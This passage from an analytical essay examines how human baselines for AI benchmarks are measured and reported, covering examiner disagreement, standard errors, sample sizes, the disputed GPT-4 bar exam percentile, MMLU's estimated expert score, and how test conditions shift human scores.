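Nearly all the disagreement came from question 2. Alpha was 0.75 on questions 1 and 3 together but −0.34 on question 2, which means the examiners disagreed more than chance would predict. Three candidates reached the correct conclusion on question 2 without naming the section of the law that decides the case. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

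The examiners disagreed because of a gap in the official marking rules, not because they were careless. The rules allow 0 or 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify how to score an answer that lacks a citation. The strict examiner treated the omission as fatal, while the others thought the candidates had explained the legal point well enough without the section number.

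One of the lenient examiners marked question 2 for all 50 candidates. If the strict examiner had marked it, the three disputed answers would have lost an average of 5.3 points. That is more than the students' standard deviation and would turn a comfortable pass of 18 into a fail. A strict examiner doesn't necessarily favour people or models, since the same examiner marks both. But if models omitted section numbers more or less often than students did, the choice of examiner would change which group came out ahead.

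### What the uncertainty of an average leaves out

The students' average of 12.04 is an estimate, because another 42 students would have averaged slightly differently. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, explains that the standard error measures this uncertainty. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, which for the Thai students is 4.65 / √42, or about 0.72 points.

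Two standard errors on each side of the average gives a 95% interval of about 10.6 to 13.5. If the 42 students were a random sample of bar candidates, one could be 95% confident that the average of all such candidates was within this range. The models' average of 13.12 is inside it, so the candidates' average could easily be that high. The models' average is even less certain, with a standard error of 4.9 / √8, or about 1.7 points, if the eight models are a sample from all the models of the time.

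This interval shows the uncertainty in the average, not how much individual students differ. It is less than 3 points wide, and all 15 students who passed scored above it. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of students score between roughly 3 and 21. Testing 4,200 students instead of 42 would shrink the interval to about 11.9 to 12.2, but their scores would be just as spread out.

Readers often confuse the standard error with the standard deviation. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* warns that the standard error can be tiny even when individuals vary a lot, and that readers may mistake error bars based on it for the spread of the data. Habibzadeh thinks that many authors choose the standard error because it makes their data look less variable. A benchmark paper that reports "human score: 40% ± 2%" needs to state which measure the 2% is. If it is a standard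 error from 60 people, the standard deviation is 2 × √60, or more than 15 points, and a model that scores 45% is well within the range of ordinary participants.

*AwarenessBench* (2026), which measures models' cognitive abilities, also tested 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. It used each group's average as a human baseline "to reduce individual-level variance". Averaging 12 people makes the group's score about three and a half times as stable as one person's, but it doesn't reduce the variation among individuals. The paper reported the highest, median and lowest scores for the models, which would have been just as useful for the people.

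### How many people a baseline needs

Researchers can work out in advance how many people they need to fix an average to within a chosen margin. If σ is the standard deviation and E is the acceptable margin of error, the number of people is:

n = (1.96σ / E)²

A standard deviation of 15 percentage points is realistic for a professional exam. The Thai students' standard deviation of 4.65 out of 30 is 15.5 percentage points, and NBME's *International Foundations of Medicine (IFOM) Clinical Science Examination Interpretation Guidelines* (2026) report a standard deviation of 16 points among 4,330 final-year medical students. To estimate the average to within 3 points with 95% confidence, researchers would need (1.96 × 15 / 3)², or about 96 people, where 1.96 is the number of standard errors that a 95% interval covers on each side of the average.

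With very small groups, the formula understates the uncertainty because researchers must also estimate the standard deviation from the same few people. Statisticians allow for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger number from the t distribution, which is 2.78 for five people. If five experts average 65% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error is 2.78 × 15 / √5, or about 19 points. Their scores are then compatible with a true average anywhere from 46% to 84%.

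| People tested | Margin of error for the average |
|---|---|
| 5 | ±18.6 points |
| 12 | ±9.5 points |
| 20 | ±7.0 points |
| 42 | ±4.7 points |
| 96 | ±3.0 points |
| 384 | ±1.5 points |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many experts, so precision quickly becomes expensive. If each expert answered 30 questions at 12 minutes per question and was paid $100 an hour, a baseline with 96 experts would cost $57,600. A baseline with 20 experts would cost $12,000 and have a margin of error of 7 points, which is small enough to detect a model's 20-point lead over the average expert but not a 5-point lead.

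Some researchers choose their sample size to reach a target margin of error. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study of how well people understand explanations of AI decisions, aimed for 50 participants in each of four groups to get a margin of about 5 percentage points. The calculation implies a standard deviation of roughly 18 points.

*PICon* (2026), which tests whether AI characters give consistent answers in interviews, instead recruited people in waves and stopped at 63, when the human averages had stabilised. This check is weaker than it appears because it compared everyone tested so far with everyone tested up to the previous wave. In the final comparison, 53 of the 63 people were in both groups, so the averages could hardly have moved far. The participants also recruited one another and were mostly Korean, so adding more people in the same way would have made the averages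 more precise but not more representative.

Testing more people doesn't make up for using too few questions. Suppose the questions on a benchmark vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and everyone answers the same 30, chosen at random. The average difficulty of those 30 will typically differ from the full benchmark's by 20 / √30, or about 3.7 points, however many people take part. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by scoring the model on the same 30 questions instead of the whole benchmark.

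The best human score depends even more on the number of people tested, and tends to rise as that number grows. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* considers requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but notes that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify. If the Thai students' scores follow a bell curve, the best of five students would score about 17 on average, and the best of 42 about 22. The two leading models lost to the best of the 42 students by one point, but would probably have beaten the best of five by three points.

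### Reporting the spread instead of a single score

A human baseline can still be meaningful when people's scores vary this much, if it reports the spread as well as the average. The number of people tested, their average, standard deviation, median and best score, and the share who passed could fit in one line of a results table. Akarajaradwong and colleagues published all of these for the Thai students, and they show that a model with 13 points would be a middling candidate and one with 20 would be among the best.

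How much this variation matters depends on the model's score. A model that scored 29 out of 30 on the Thai exam would be 3.6 standard deviations above the average student, and it would come out ahead under any reasonable choice of human score. Whether a model that scored 13 came out ahead would depend almost entirely on which human score was chosen.

Even when the distribution of scores is published, a small group gives imprecise percentiles as well as imprecise averages. For example, 36% of the Thai students passed, but the 95% interval for that share is roughly 21% to 50%. A short exam also makes the lasting differences between people look larger than they are, because specialism and luck don't average out much over a few questions. The student who scored 21 would probably do somewhat worse on another three questions.

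An estimate of the spread can itself be very uncertain when it comes from only a few people. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos from wearable cameras, reports results from five people who answered all 1,632 questions, which took 465 hours in total. It gives the standard deviation across the five for each type of task, which is good practice and still rare. But if a standard deviation from five people comes out at 5 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14.

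Some of the variation may also have nothing to do with ability. For *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), researchers recruited 517 people online to solve puzzles in small simulated worlds. Scores varied widely, and the researchers thought this often reflected effort rather than skill. They took the 80th-percentile score among 20 attempts at each puzzle and combined these scores into a single "human" meant to represent the average engaged person.

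Discounting people who didn't try is reasonable, but combining the 80th-percentile attempt at each puzzle can produce a "human" far better than almost any participant. Suppose each puzzle is marked right or wrong, and 30% of attempts at each one succeed. The 80th-percentile attempt at every puzzle is then correct, so the combined human scores 100% although the average participant scores 30%. Publishing the full range of participants' scores beside the combined score would let readers see how much of the result comes from the method.

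Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, make a broader case for reporting distributions. They took 30 questions from each of nine existing benchmarks of social and everyday reasoning, on subjects such as irony, dark humour and moral judgement. The 117 participants gave 2,685 responses, about ten per question. They rated each option from 0 to 100 instead of picking one, then rated their confidence.

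On average, participants agreed with the benchmarks' official answers only 69.7% of the time. In a test of whether remarks are supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In that test, the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is officially labelled "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 22. People often chose middling ratings with high confidence, so many of these ratings reflected deliberate judgement rather than confusion.

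Ying and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare a model's answers with the full distribution of human answers, and that a majority vote discards useful information. They limit this advice to benchmarks that test whether AI thinks like people, and accept that other criteria may apply to tests of expert ability.

On exam-style benchmarks, the distribution of human scores helps show how good a model's score is, but the distribution of human answers shouldn't replace the answer key. If 60% of doctors choose the wrong dose for a drug, the dose is still wrong, and a model shouldn't get credit for making the same mistake.

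The exception is a question on which the experts who set the standard disagree. In the Thai exam, the three examiners gave one of the disputed answers 1, 7 and 8 points. The average is 5.3, a mark none of them gave.

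## How the choice of comparison group changes a model's rank

A model's percentile depends on the comparison group as well as on its score. The best-documented example is GPT-4's result on the American bar exam. OpenAI ranked GPT-4 near the top of test takers in 2023, but a later analysis placed the same score slightly below the middle of a stronger group.

### The "top 10%" claim

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score of 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile of examinees (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored 213, which OpenAI put at about the 10th percentile.

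The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half from six essays and two longer exercises, in which candidates might draft a legal memo from a file of documents. OpenAI's collaborators ran the test and wrote their own paper about it. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), the final version of that paper, reports 297 points, one fewer than OpenAI reported.

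OpenAI's report lists sources for its percentiles on other exams, such as the SAT, but not on the bar exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the bar exam percentile to its probable source, a footnote in the March 2023 draft of the collaborators' paper. The footnote mentions a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration". According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the researchers had used the chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois.

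Few percentile charts were available. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the Uniform Bar Exam, doesn't publish percentiles for total scores. Illinois used to publish them for its own exam, which was similar but not identical.

Most people who take the February exam have already failed in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat examinees and 284 first-timers. The median score on the state's charts was about 264 in February, compared with 282 in July. Ranking GPT-4 against the February group therefore meant comparing it largely with people who had recently failed.

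Martínez compared the same GPT-4 scores with those of three other groups. The percentiles for the first two groups in this table come from the Illinois charts, and the rest are his own estimates.

| Comparison group | Total score (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Written answers (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February examinees | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July examinees | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time examinees | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
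| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's rank falls by about 45 percentile points from the first row to the last, although its answers and scores are the same in every row. Its rank changes most on the written half, where it scored 140, higher than about two-thirds of February examinees but only about one in seven of the first-time examinees who passed.

The paper's abstract and discussion put the model at the 48th percentile of the last group overall, but its results table gives the 45th. The 45th fits the published method better, because a separate table puts a score of 300 at the 48th percentile of this group and 290 at the 31st, so a score of 298 should be at about the 45th.

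### Estimating percentiles from a pass rate

Martínez had no official percentiles for first-timers, so he estimated the distribution of their scores. He assumed it was normal, so he needed only an average and a standard deviation.

According to the NCBE, first-time examinees average 143.8 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the written half to have about the same average and spread, so Martínez doubled 143.8 to get an average total of 287.6.

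He then worked out the standard deviation from the share of people who pass:

σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the number of standard deviations between them. On a bell curve, the share of people who fail determines z. Martínez used data from New York, the state with the most examinees, where the pass mark is 266. If about 27% of first-timers fail, for example, z is −0.61 and the standard deviation is (266 − 287.6) / −0.61, or about 35 points. His published percentiles imply roughly the same value.

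GPT-4's score of 298 is then (298 − 287.6) / 35, or 0.30 standard deviations above the average. About 61.7% of a bell curve is below that point, so the score is at the 62nd percentile.

To rank the model against people who passed, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. That is 30.8% of first-timers. The model's percentile among the rest is:

(0.617 − 0.308) / (1 − 0.308) ≈ 0.45

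Of every 1,000 first-time examinees, 617 score below 298, and 308 of those fail. The model therefore outscores 309 of the 692 who pass, or about 45%.

### How far the new estimates can be trusted

The standard deviation is the least certain part of the calculation because it comes from a national average and one state's pass rate. If New York's first-timers average three points less than first-timers nationally, the same pass rate implies a standard deviation of about 30 instead of 35.

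Another reason to think 35 is slightly too high is that it is about twice the standard deviation of each half of the exam. The standard deviation of the total would be that large only if people's scores on the two halves were perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 33.

Neither problem changes the conclusion much. With a standard deviation of 30, GPT-4 would be at the 64th percentile of first-timers and the 49th of those who passed. With a standard deviation of 40, it would be at the 60th and the 41st. For GPT-4's score of 298 to be at the 90th percentile of first-timers with a standard deviation of 35, the average first-timer would have to score about 253, a failing score in every state that uses the exam.

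The group that Martínez calls "qualified attorneys" also leaves out the many lawyers who failed on their first attempt and passed later. Those lawyers probably tend to have lower scores, so GPT-4's percentile among all newly qualified lawyers would be somewhat higher than 45. Its percentile among experienced lawyers is unknown, since they haven't taken the exam for years and may have forgotten much of what they revised.

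There is also doubt about the score itself. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test 50 times, the model got 75.6% of the questions right on average, almost exactly the original 75.7%. But he had no comparable check on the written answers, which Katz and colleagues had marked themselves. Two of them, a law professor and a practising lawyer, discussed each answer, compared it with good answers that state bars had published, and agreed on a score.

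Official markers train together, follow a detailed scheme for each question, and practise on 30 anonymous essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not replicate this process. They say they marked conservatively and that outside lawyers who saw a selection of the answers gave marks at least as high. It is still unclear what 140 means on the official scale, because the example answers came without scores.

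This uncertainty affects GPT-4's percentile more than whether it passes. If the true score for the written half were nine points lower, GPT-4 would score 289 and still pass comfortably. But it would drop from the 62nd percentile to about the 52nd among first-time takers, and from the 45th to about the 30th among those who passed. Martínez estimates that on the written half alone, it would be below the 5th percentile of those who passed.

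Katz and Bommarito, the original researchers, told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They considered it conservative because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and because the chart predated the pandemic, which may have set back law students' learning.

These replies don't address the main objection, which is that most February examinees had already failed the exam. If students were weaker after the pandemic, GPT-4 would rank higher in every group, but first-time examinees' average score would have to fall by more than 30 points for the model to reach the 90th percentile. The main text of the researchers' final paper, published in 2024, gives no overall percentile. It compares GPT-4 with the pass marks and with the average student's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

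### Which group is the right one

The February percentile is a reasonable estimate of GPT-4's rank among February examinees, but presenting it as a rank among bar examinees in general was a mistake. In remarks at a legal education course, quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, the critic suggested two better groups: first-time examinees or, for a comparison with lawyers, people who passed.

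First-timers are the better choice for most purposes. They include both strong and weak candidates, and each person counts only once. July examinees are a less suitable group because about 23% of them nationally are repeating the exam. People who passed are the right group for a claim about lawyers, but a model that scored 269 would be at the 0th percentile of this group, even though it outscored nearly a third of first-timers.

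The choice of comparison group also affects how much progress a model seems to have made. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 gained 80 percentile points on GPT-3.5. Among first-time examinees, the gain was 60 points, from the 2nd percentile to the 62nd, which is still a very large improvement in a single generation of models.

The choice of comparison group matters less when a score is very high. According to the percentile charts and estimates in Martínez's paper, a score of 350 is above the 99th percentile of February and July examinees, at the 96th of first-timers and at the 94th of those who passed. A model that scored 350, much better than GPT-4, would therefore be in the top 10% of any of these groups.

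### Later citations of the 90th percentile

Some later papers include the correction. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), which trains smaller models on bar exam questions, reports the lower percentiles and explains the problem with using February examinees as the comparison group.

Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) still repeat the original figure in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, writing that GPT-4 passed the bar exam "at approximately the 90th percentile among human test-takers". They mention neither the February group nor the later estimates. This one example doesn't show how common the uncorrected figure is in 2026.

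Publicity may have helped the figure to spread. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, a press release from Katz's university, Illinois Tech, says that GPT-4 scored 75% on the bar exam, compared with an average of 68%, and that this put it in the 90th percentile. But the 75% and the 68% are for the multiple-choice questions only, while the 90th percentile is for the whole exam. A reader could easily conclude that scoring seven percentage points more than the average student is enough to beat 90% of examinees.

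### Pass marks and percentiles

A pass mark doesn't depend on who else takes the exam, so it requires no choice of comparison group. States that use the Uniform Bar Exam set their pass marks between 260 and 273, so GPT-4's 298 is a pass in all of them. This is the best-supported claim about its result, since neither the February chart nor the doubts about marking comes close to refuting it.

The same grade can correspond to very different percentiles. Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, are graded from 1 to 5. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 got a 4 in both chemistry and the harder of the two calculus courses. That put it between the 71st and 88th percentiles in chemistry but only between the 43rd and 59th in calculus, because a larger share of the calculus students earned a 5.

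The bell curve for first-time bar examinees lets readers compare GPT-4's score with several reference points. The last three scores in this table are estimates that assume a standard deviation of 35.

| Yardstick | Score | GPT-4's 298 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common pass mark | 270 | 28 points above |
| Average first-timer | 288 | 10 points above |
| Median first-timer who passed | 301 | 3 points below |
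| Top 10% of first-timers | 332 | 34 points below |
| Top 1% of first-timers | 369 | 71 points below |

By these estimates, GPT-4 scored above the average candidate and close to the typical candidate who passed, but far below the top 10%. As with the models tested on the Thai bar exam, how good its result looks depends on which human score the reader compares it with.

Percentiles above the pass mark on a licensing exam are also a weaker measure of ability than they seem, because examinees gain little from extra points once they are safely over the line. The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* describes a talk in which the critic of the 90th percentile figure compared bar examinees to recruits who must run a mile in seven minutes and see no reason to train for a faster time. A model could therefore outrank candidates who would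 have scored higher if they had needed to. The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, is different because a higher score can get an applicant into a better school.

As on the medical licensing exam, luck can decide whether a person or model near the pass mark passes. Hwang and colleagues tested a model on 14 past papers from an American exam for nuclear reactor operators. Candidates needed 80% to pass a paper of about 50 questions, and examiners did not round scores up. The best version of the model answered 79.77% of all the questions correctly but passed eight of the 14 papers.

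A candidate with an 80% chance of getting each question right would pass a 50-question exam with an 80% pass mark a little under 60% of the time. A single pass or fail is therefore weak evidence of whether a model's underlying accuracy is above or below the pass mark.

Hwang and colleagues argue that using the real pass mark lets them assess a model and a human on identical terms. Both do have to meet the same standard, but a pass mark is not a human baseline, because it doesn't show how well human candidates score. A model that scores 80% would be nearly as good as the candidates if most of them score about 82%, but well behind if most score 95%.

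### Average and top examinees in AGIEval

Some benchmarks report two human scores instead of only an average. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) contains 8,062 questions from exams such as the SAT, the LSAT, China's university entrance exam (the Gaokao) and its exam for lawyers. It compares models with the average of all examinees and with "top" performance, which usually means the top 1%.

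GPT-4 scored above the average examinee on the SAT, the LSAT and mathematics competitions, but below the top examinees. A reader who saw only the comparison with the average might wrongly conclude that GPT-4 had overtaken people on these exams.

The two human scores don't mean the same thing on every exam. For the lawyers' exam, "top" means the top 10% instead of the top 1%. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the top 10% begins about 19 points above the average and the top 1% about 35. A model could therefore reach the top human level on the lawyers' exam with a score that would be 16 points too low on another exam with the same average and spread.

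The average examinee also varies from one exam to the next. About 12 million people take the Gaokao each year, while mathematics competitions attract far fewer students, most of whom presumably like mathematics. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored at about the 89th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, but only between the 6th and 12th on one high-school competition, the AMC 10, and between the 45th and 66th on the more advanced AMC 12. Stronger competitors explain only part of the gap, because competition questions also require more inventive solutions.

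The people and the models also did not answer the same sets of questions. Zhong and colleagues removed every question that needed a human marker, and their LSAT questions come from exams held over 25 years, so no examinee sat that combination. They also estimated several human figures by converting exam scores to a scale of 100, and a converted score isn't necessarily the percentage of questions a person got right.

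Scores on the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, run from 130 to 170. By the formula that OpenAI used, someone who answers half of the questions correctly gets 150. Dividing 150 by the maximum of 170 would turn that 50% accuracy into 88%, while subtracting the minimum of 130 from both numbers first would give the correct 50%. Readers need to know which conversion researchers used before they compare a human score with a model's accuracy.

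### MMLU's estimate for experts

MMLU, one of the most widely used exam-style benchmarks, has an expert score that nobody measured directly. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Students found many of them in free online practice materials for real exams.

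One of the paper's two human scores comes from people without special training, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, who answered 34.5% of the questions correctly. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would give 25%. If these participants guessed at random whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew only about 13% of the answers, because 13% plus a quarter of the remaining 87% is roughly 34.5%.

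Hendrycks and colleagues estimate expert accuracy at 89.8%. Where they had data from the real exam, they used the accuracy of an examinee at the 95th percentile, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. For other subjects they made "an educated guess". They do not say in that passage how many of the 57 subjects required a guess.

The 89.8% is useful as a rough target for a model that aims to match strong candidates in every subject, but it doesn't describe any actual person. The examinee at the 95th percentile in medicine is a different person from the one at the 95th percentile in law, and neither would do nearly as well on the other's exam. A small invented example shows the effect:

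| Examinee | Medicine | Law | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 87% | 40% | 45% | 57% |
| Law student | 35% | 88% | 30% | 51% |
| Physics student | 40% | 35% | 92% | 56% |
| Best score in each subject | 87% | 88% | 92% | 89% |

The combined "expert" averages 89%, although no one in the group averages more than 57%. With 57 subjects instead of three, the gap between the combined expert and the best individual would probably be even larger. A model that averaged 70% would outscore each of the three students by at least 13 points and still be well below "expert level".

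The combined score also doesn't measure how specialists perform in their own fields. Candidates for medical licensing exams are mostly students and recent graduates, not experienced doctors. Specialists might do better than the best candidates on questions about their daily work and worse on material they last studied at university. The combined score in *SciPredict* did at least come from specialists' real answers to the benchmark's questions.

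Using the 95th percentile instead of the average raises the estimate of human accuracy considerably. If accuracy on a typical exam has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average examinee scores about 16 points below the 95th percentile, and an estimate based on average examinees would be about 73% instead of 89.8%. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it would be about 65%.

GPT-4's 2023 score of 86.4% on MMLU was three points below the estimate for experts, but it would have been at least 13 points above an estimate based on average examinees.

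## How test conditions change human scores

The same people can score very differently on the same questions when the test conditions change. Anyone who reports that "humans scored 81%" also needs to say how long people had, what they could see or look up, and how many tries they got. The best measurements of this effect come from tests of vision and reading, where researchers can easily change one condition at a time.

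### Two ways to look at the same picture

Kang and colleagues, who audited how visual benchmarks report human scores, also measured how much those scores depend on viewing conditions. They took 96 questions from each of ten benchmarks and reduced each question to two answer options, so blind guessing would average 50%. In total, 153 people gave 35,136 answers: 100 worked online, 20 worked in person, and another 33 answered some of the questions with the benchmarks' original options.

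Participants saw an image either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short for eye movements, or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either before or after the image. The hardest of the four conditions was the brief view with the question afterwards, and the easiest was the unlimited view with the question first. Every participant worked under all four conditions, with different questions in each, and every question appeared in all four.

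The table gives the online participants' accuracy. The model counts in its two middle rows follow from the accuracies that Kang and colleagues published.

| Viewing time | Question first appears | Human accuracy | Models that beat people (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% | 13 |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% | 13 |
| Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% | 7 |
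| Unlimited | Before the image | 81.0% | 6 |

Human accuracy differed by 14 points between the hardest and easiest conditions. The difference was 24 points on the RealWorldQA benchmark and 7 on SugarCrepe. Seven of the 20 models scored above people in the hardest condition and below people in the easiest.

The full range is somewhat artificial, because few researchers would give people only 80 milliseconds to look at a benchmark image. When viewing time was unlimited, showing people the question first raised their accuracy by 5 points, but this moved them ahead of only one more model, which had led them by a tenth of a point. The strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people in all four conditions.

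The number of answer options affected scores more than any change a researcher would be likely to make to the viewing conditions. On 192 questions, participants given the original two to five options scored 16 to 21 percentage points lower than other participants given only two. In the easiest viewing condition, accuracy was 57.8% with the original options and 73.6% with two.

Most of that drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. The same adjustment for guessing as for MMLU gives the share of answers that people knew:

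k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

Here a is their accuracy and g is the accuracy of blind guessing, which was 50% with two options and about 25% with the original options. In the easiest condition, people knew 47% of the answers with two options, (0.736 − 0.5) / 0.5, and 44% with the original options, (0.578 − 0.25) / 0.75.

Either format allows a fair comparison if people and models both use it. GPT-4.1 scored 83.5% on these questions with two options and 66.3% with the original ones, beating people by 9.9 points in the first format and 8.5 in the second. But comparing the model's 66.3% on the original format with people's 73.6% on the two-option format would wrongly suggest that people were about 7 points ahead.

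### The missing 38 points on V*

Kang and colleagues could not reproduce the published human score of 98.95% on V*, a benchmark that tests whether models notice small details in large images. Their participants scored 60.6% in the easiest condition and between 47.8% and 51.7%, about as good as guessing, in the other three.

They call the comparison approximate because the published score covers the whole benchmark in its original format, while theirs covers 96 questions with two options each. Neither difference is likely to explain a 38-point gap. Two options should make the questions easier, and the choice of 96 questions would typically move a score near 99% by about one point.

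The display is a more likely cause, because the images were at most 6.7 inches wide and participants could not zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see. On one V* question, no more than two of five people answered correctly in any condition, while 13 of the 14 models that read the image and question together did. Kang and colleagues did not test people with a zoom function, so this explanation is unconfirmed. They recommend that researchers either let people zoom in or label the human score as limited by the display. They say the mismatch does not diminish the original work, given its more modest purpose.

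### Early claims of superhuman reading

Some early claims that AI had overtaken people relied on much looser human tests. By 2023, the best specialised systems outscored people on six of the ten language tasks in SuperGLUE and on both versions of SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores had come from.

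On seven of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a sample of the questions given to the systems. The smallest sample was 100 of the 3,245 yes-or-no questions in BoolQ. People scored 89.0% on that sample, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4% on the full set. With 100 questions, the human score has a standard error of √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or about 3 points, so the system's 3.4-point lead could easily be due to which questions people happened to get.

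Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on six others, and some rates were never published. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have lowered human scores, which is plausible, but they did not test this by paying people more to answer the same questions. Many papers also omitted the number of participants, their backgrounds, and the training or instructions they received.

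The answer keys contained errors too. For a question about what changes an object's motion, one key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A person who gives both answers the same label loses a mark, while a system trained on similar questions may learn patterns that match the key even where the key is wrong. In another task, people judge whether a word has the same meaning in two phrases. According to the key, "line" has the same meaning in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line", but 14 of 25 people at a Danish conference disagreed.

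Declerck and colleagues conclude that the evidence did not support claims of superhuman performance, but did not show that people were still better either. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but the old human scores are still flawed, so a researcher who wants to know how far a new model is ahead of people on these tasks would need to test people again.

### Time limits

Scores from real exams avoid some of these problems because examinees usually answer the whole paper and have good reasons to try. But examinees work under conditions that models rarely share, most obviously a time limit.

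*Are Speeded Tests Unfair?* distinguishes power tests, which give people enough time to finish, from speeded tests, which most people can't finish in time. On a speeded test, the human score partly measures pace, so a model that answers in seconds has an advantage unrelated to knowledge.

Weiner, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students*, argue that medical exams should give everyone double time. They cite evidence that slower students do as well on average as faster ones when everyone can finish. In an experiment they describe, senior trainee doctors diagnosing written cases made 37% more errors if they saw cues that they were behind schedule than the others did, although both groups had the same amount of time. The same proportional increase in errors would lower an exam candidate's score from 80% to about 73%.

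Some time limits may have little effect on scores. Candidates in the veterinary exams described in *Identification of parameters for electronic distance examinations* had 90 seconds per question and used 47 to 57 seconds on average, so most of them would probably have gained little from extra time. A benchmark paper that uses exam scores could report the share of examinees who finished, which would show whether the limit mattered.

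Time limits affect AI agents as well. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write new tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. One agent, Kimi K3, scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with three hours, because it needed time to test its drafts on the other model and adjust them.

Equal time is hard to define when models and people work so differently. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares a model with contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students. Contestants had five hours for three tasks and could revise their programs, while the model gave a single response per run. The contestants had far more time, but the model probably produced its answer much faster than any of them could have.

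### Books, notes and search engines

Most professional exams are closed-book, although professionals routinely look things up. *STEM exam performance* (Mizori, Sadiq and colleagues, 2024) combined eight studies of university students and found that open-book scores were 5.9 points higher on average (95% interval 2.8 to 9.0). The effect varied greatly, and three of the studies found no significant difference. Some of the exams moved online during the pandemic, so access to books was not the only change.

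The effect was larger in a medical school exam described in *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, where the odds of a correct answer were 2.26 times as high with books as without. At those odds, a student who would get 70% of the questions right without books would get about 84% with them. Books helped more with recall questions than with those that required understanding or application. A closed-book test of facts therefore puts people at a particular disadvantage against models, which have been trained on vast amounts of text.

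A model may also have tools that the human examinees lack. Claude Fable 5.2 had tools for *Humanity's Last Exam*, so the natural comparison is with experts who can use a library and a search engine. They might do much better than experts relying on memory.

### Effort and fatigue

Paid participants may also try less hard than examinees. In *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), Gneezy, List and colleagues offered students at two American and four Shanghai high schools incentives to try hard on a test. The American students improved substantially, but the Shanghai students, who do very well on such tests anyway, did not.

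According to The Hechinger Report, the experiment implied that the United States might have ranked 19th instead of 36th in mathematics on PISA, an international school test, if its students had received such incentives. Andreas Schleicher, a PISA official, rejected the idea that the lack of payment distorts the rankings. Even if he is right about PISA, a bonus for correct answers seems a sensible precaution when researchers recruit people for a human baseline.

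Examinees' effort is difficult to judge after a test. *Identifying low test-taking effort during low-stakes tests* describes a medical progress test in Berlin with a three-hour limit. The fastest fifth of participants took 41 minutes on average, and the slowest fifth took 2 hours and 40 minutes. The fast group reported much less effort, and so did people with low scores. But some of these participants may have stopped trying because they didn't know the answers, so excluding everyone who reports low effort could make a human baseline too high.

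The evidence on fatigue is more mixed. *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time* reviews research showing that people tend to answer less accurately and make more rapid guesses as a test goes on. Yet in *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue*, students who sat three long exams did no worse on the second 50 questions than on the first 50. On one exam, they scored 74% on the first 50 and 79% on the second 50.

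*Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests* (2016) reports that scores in Danish schools fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for every hour later in the day that pupils took a test. On an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is about a seventh of a point. Fatigue probably matters little in a two-hour exam, but it could matter much more for the five people who each spent about 93 hours answering every question in *SOMA*.

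*STREAM (ChemBio)* requires reports to state how much time people had and what resources they could use. It warns that researchers who make too little effort to get good performance can underestimate people as well as models. An artificially low human score could make a model look more dangerous than it is.

### First, second and third attempts

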